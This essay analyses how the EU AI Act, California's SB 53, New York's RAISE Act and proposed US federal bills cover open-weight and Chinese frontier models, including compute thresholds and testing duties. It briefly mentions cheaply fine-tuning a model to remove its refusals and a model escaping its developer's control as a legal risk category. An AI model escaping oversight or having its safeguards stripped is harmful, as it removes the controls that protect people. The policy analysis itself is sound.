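The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges money. This includes releasing the weights for download. Under Article 53, developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two requirements, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

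To qualify for this exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users or require separate agreements for some commercial uses. Meta's Llama licence has such a user limit, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate. These developers publish the weights but probably don't qualify.

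The exemption doesn't apply at all to models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. This makes sense, because outsiders can work out some of the missing documentation from a published model, but publishing the weights doesn't reduce the harm the model could do. The Act's preamble says compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release, which makes early notice to the Commission especially valuable.

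The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will, though it can argue that its model is an exception. A common estimate of the operations needed for the main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. So the presumption covers an American open-weight model from 2024 but not one of the best-known Chinese ones. (Meta has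 until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1, because it released the model before the rules began to apply.)

The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities are equivalent, judging by benchmarks, number of users and other criteria. It could in principle designate GLM-5.3 for its hacking skill, regardless of how much computing power Z.ai used. But the Act's standard is the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an open model several months behind them might escape designation. The White House's "state-of-the-art" condition could leave out such a model for the same reason.

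Once a model counts as a systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. According to the preamble, the developer should do this particularly before release. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it still decides whether to publish the model.

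According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could test an open model without the developer's help. It could also order the developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but the order would not affect copies already downloaded.

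These powers extend to Chinese companies, and a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Alibaba, which sells a great deal in Europe, has much more reason to take a fine seriously than a start-up that only posts weights.

The Act also does little about modified copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars to remove a model's refusals would use far less than that.

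### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which seems to cover publishing weights.

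Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. A large developer that has promised in its framework to test models for dangerous skills must therefore do so, but it largely chooses the tests and the pass mark, and the state does no testing itself. Only large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

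SB 53 is also poorly suited to addressing hacking. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack seems to fall outside this definition if a criminal uses an open model to write the exploit but directs the attack personally. The June order's tests are meant to anticipate roughly this kind of misuse.

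The definition lets a developer disregard dangerous information that the public can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model. The developer therefore couldn't dismiss a risk just because a rival's open model already gives out the same information.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, with the same thresholds and the same definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it might cover the developer of a downloaded model if someone runs that model on a server in Manhattan. Large developers must also register with a new state office.

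The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more relevant to Chinese models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December and a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement does not mention distillation.

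New York may still end up testing models. On November 10, Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University that is to independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the new office review companies' frameworks, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The act doesn't require companies to give the centre their models, but the centre could download an open-weight model.

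Neither state could easily enforce its law against Moonshot or Z.ai. Both laws can apply to foreign companies, but only large developers can be fined, and a state attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction and then find assets to collect from. The states could more easily enforce their laws against Hugging Face and the cloud companies that host Chinese models, but hosting a model doesn't make a company its developer. Modifying someone else's model doesn't either. California counts the original training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a frontier developer must apparently have used that much computing power itself.

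### Has Washington overridden the state laws?

No federal law had overridden the state laws by early December. President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation in December 2025, and The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) that California would be hit hardest. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the government would have to win in court or get Congress to act. 張 found that Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by November 4.

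States have continued to regulate AI. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Why compute thresholds miss capable models

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when no one can yet measure what the model can do. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it is becoming less reliable. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

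The models below the compute threshold include some that advanced the frontier. The compute count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is still consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. If they did, the state laws would cover the models that worried the White House most, but not many of the others.

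If one of the leading closed developers usually stays below 10^26 operations, open-weight developers with less computing power probably do too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may therefore cover very few of the exempt models, even though neither law exempts open-weight models. Nobody can be sure, because most developers keep secret how much computing power they use.

Training methods also keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Distillation lowers the weaker model's total further, because the computing power used to train the stronger model isn't counted.

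Anthropic wants a lower training-compute threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to cover more Claude models and possibly to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving. He also blamed the higher threshold for leaving the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. That is hard to check, since OpenAI's models were responsible and Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI trained them. The break-in might not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, because it caused no known injuries or billion-dollar losses.

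A threshold of 10^25 would still miss a model like DeepSeek V3. McCandlish therefore argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses as a way to pace AI development, would be a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or other later training. For example, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would have the same pretraining loss even though they differ in hacking skill.

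### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23. The bill would write much of the state laws into federal law, and it covers open weights more explicitly than they do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment the same way as SB 53. It also lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification, after which a developer would have to publish a new report with its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a closed model and published the weights a year later might therefore have to assess it again. Nobody has reported a rule for that case in the White House framework.

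Larger developers would have more duties. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report at or before release. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a risk framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a federally licensed private organisation to assess continually whether their precautions were good enough. Government staff wouldn't test the models, and no developer would have to pass an assessment before releasing one.

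The commerce secretary could, however, suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. But without a test before release, the secretary might not learn that an open model was dangerous until after it was published.

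The bill covers hacking better than the state laws do because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon". But the help counts only if it is of a kind "that is not publicly available", so a developer might defend its open model on grounds of marginal risk, arguing that people can already get the same help from other open models.

The official in charge could also raise the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 by regulation, but could not lower it. The bill tells that official to take account of better algorithms, yet these are a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold in either direction.

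A Chinese company would be covered if it operated "in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase broad enough to include Alibaba and probably Moonshot. Federal prosecutors would have more leverage than a state attorney general, but they would still struggle to collect a fine in China.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A broader draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the new bill's summary mentions no time limit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors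 will have to reintroduce it.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further by requiring the Energy Department to run a compulsory testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill expressly counts releasing an open-source system as deployment, and the penalty for breaking its rules would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It is the clearest proposal for government testing of open models before release, but its compute threshold would probably leave most of them out.

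### OpenAI's proposal

In early June, as Trump signed that month's order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that Congress adopt the common parts of the three state laws, override state laws on the same risks, and eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would first need more staff, money and access to classified computers. It could recommend changes but not block a release, which is a weaker power than Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to have. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

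The paper does not mention open weights. Its evaluation requirement would apply to "the most capable frontier models", which would presumably include a sufficiently strong open model. But parts of the plan assume a closed model. OpenAI wants CAISI to judge the risk of the "deployed system" with its safeguards, and to set rules for when a later version needs another evaluation. Neither task is straightforward when anyone can modify the model.

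The same problem affects OpenAI's proposal to keep unevaluated frontier systems off federal computers. The evaluation would cover the system as an agency uses it, "rather than the underlying model in isolation". Two cloud companies could host Kimi K3 with different filters, and each version might need its own evaluation. CAISI's existing tests of Chinese models mostly measure what the model itself can do, so they might not be enough for either version. The ban would give Chinese developers some reason to cooperate if they wanted federal customers.
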